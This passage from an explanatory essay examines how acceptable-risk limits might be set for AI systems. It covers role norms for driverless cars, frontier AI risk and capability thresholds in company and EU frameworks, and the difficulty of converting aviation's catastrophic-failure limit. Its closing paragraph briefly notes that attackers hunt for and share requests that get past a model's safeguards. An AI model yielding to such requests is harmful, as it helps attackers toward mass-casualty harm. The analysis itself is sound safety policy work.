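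These experiments produce neat data, but their results are inconsistent with each other and with people's real choices, which makes them an unreliable basis for a proxy. An agent could take more or less risk with someone's savings depending on which questionnaire its developer happened to use. As a starting point, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest placing users in general classes of risk attitude instead of learning each person's attitude from scratch. This is less precise, but financial advisers do much the same when they ask new clients to choose between "cautious", "balanced" and "adventurous".

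### Norms for the job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that an AI system follow the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in that role negotiate and agree on those standards. Passengers who are late for a flight might speed in their own cars, but they can't expect a taxi driver to speed, because the driver's job includes duties to pedestrians and other drivers as well as to the passenger. A driverless taxi could have the same duties, however recklessly its passengers drive themselves. Britain's standard of the careful and competent driver is already a norm of this kind.

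This approach conflicts with step 7 more fundamentally than the details of any one limit do. The seven steps produce a single harm weight, λ, for every kind of decision, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect many AI systems with different standards for different jobs. They think a system should learn a numerical reward from people only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Drivers do trade time against safety, but that doesn't show that patients would want a medical system to trade them at the same rate.

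Role norms have weaknesses too. Norms for human jobs assume human abilities, so a machine with faster reactions than any person might meet them and still cause deaths it could easily have prevented. The negotiation over these norms may also leave out people they affect, as when a city decides about a dam without asking the village below it. And a planner can't use "drive carefully" to decide whether to add 910 million miles of careful driving to the roads.

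### Thresholds for frontier AI

The hardest case for step 7 is the risk that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. No human activity has an accident record that fits this risk, so some researchers have looked at industries that already set limits on rare disasters, such as aviation and nuclear power.

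Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discussed this approach in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is a limit on risk itself, such as a maximum yearly probability of an attack that kills a certain number of people. A capability threshold is an ability that a model must not have without extra safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. They considered risk thresholds more principled but much harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also thought that regulators, not companies, had the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

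Companies' published rules have mostly been based on what models can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk before OpenAI released a model that could make existing routes to such harm easier. It didn't set a maximum probability for that harm.

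The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also sets no numerical limit on risk and leaves developers to judge what is acceptable. Developers who sign it have to define levels of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and justify which levels they would accept. They also have to include a safety margin and not go ahead with a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

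### Converting an aviation limit

The missing number could come from aviation. Regulators require that any one catastrophic failure in an airliner's systems be expected no more than once in a billion flight hours. European railways have a similar target for technical failures, and *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience* proposes a method for applying the railway criteria to driverless cars.

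The aviation limit has an origin that Starr would have recognised. As the European guidance on aircraft systems explains, past experience showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance among them:

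$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

So the number began as a tolerated risk. A developer who applies it to AI is using the accident rate of old airliners to judge a completely different danger.

Suppose the developer wants a yearly limit on the chance that a model causes a catastrophe killing a million people. The limit depends on what counts as a flight hour for the model, whether it covers one kind of failure or all of them, and whether it should become stricter when more people would die. In the table, an airliner carries 150 people, and a billion people each use the model for ten hours a year.

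| How the developer converts the limit | Yearly limit for the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The model counts as one aircraft that flies all year | 1 in 114,000 |
| The same, but with aviation's allowance for all system failures together | 1 in 1,100 |
| One aircraft and one failure, adjusted for the number of deaths | 1 in 760 million |
| Each hour of use counts as a flight hour | Ten catastrophes a year |
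| Each hour of use, adjusted for the number of deaths | 1 in 670 |

The first row is one in a billion multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. The fourth is one in a billion multiplied by 10 billion hours of use, which gives an absurd result, even though Starr also divided risk by hours of exposure. The strictest limit in the table is more than seven billion times as strict as the loosest. Asking the public how much safer than an airliner an AI model should be would do very little to resolve this difference. If people said "five times", roughly their answer for cars, every row would change by a factor of only five.

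Even the rows that look more sensible have odd implications. A 1 in 114,000 chance per year of a million deaths is about nine expected deaths a year, slightly fewer than the same-day delivery service would cause with human drivers. A system that used only λ and expected deaths would rate the AI model as safer. Someone could reasonably accept the deliveries and reject the model, because a country can cancel the deliveries after the first few deaths.

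Aviation also had a way to correct its mistakes. Investigators studied each crash, and manufacturers changed their aircraft before thousands of further flights. Starr's account of trial, error and correction describes this history fairly well, and the history gives people some reason to trust the limit that came out of it. People can't learn to prevent catastrophes that kill a million people in the same way, because they would have to go through a long series of them first.

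Engineers can also test how often a valve or a sensor fails and combine the results into an estimate for the whole aircraft. A model that helps an attacker doesn't fail at random. The attacker looks for a request that gets past the safeguards, and may then share it with others. A model could meet a borrowed limit of 1 in 114,000 by its developer's estimate and be far above it a month later, even if the model hasn't changed.
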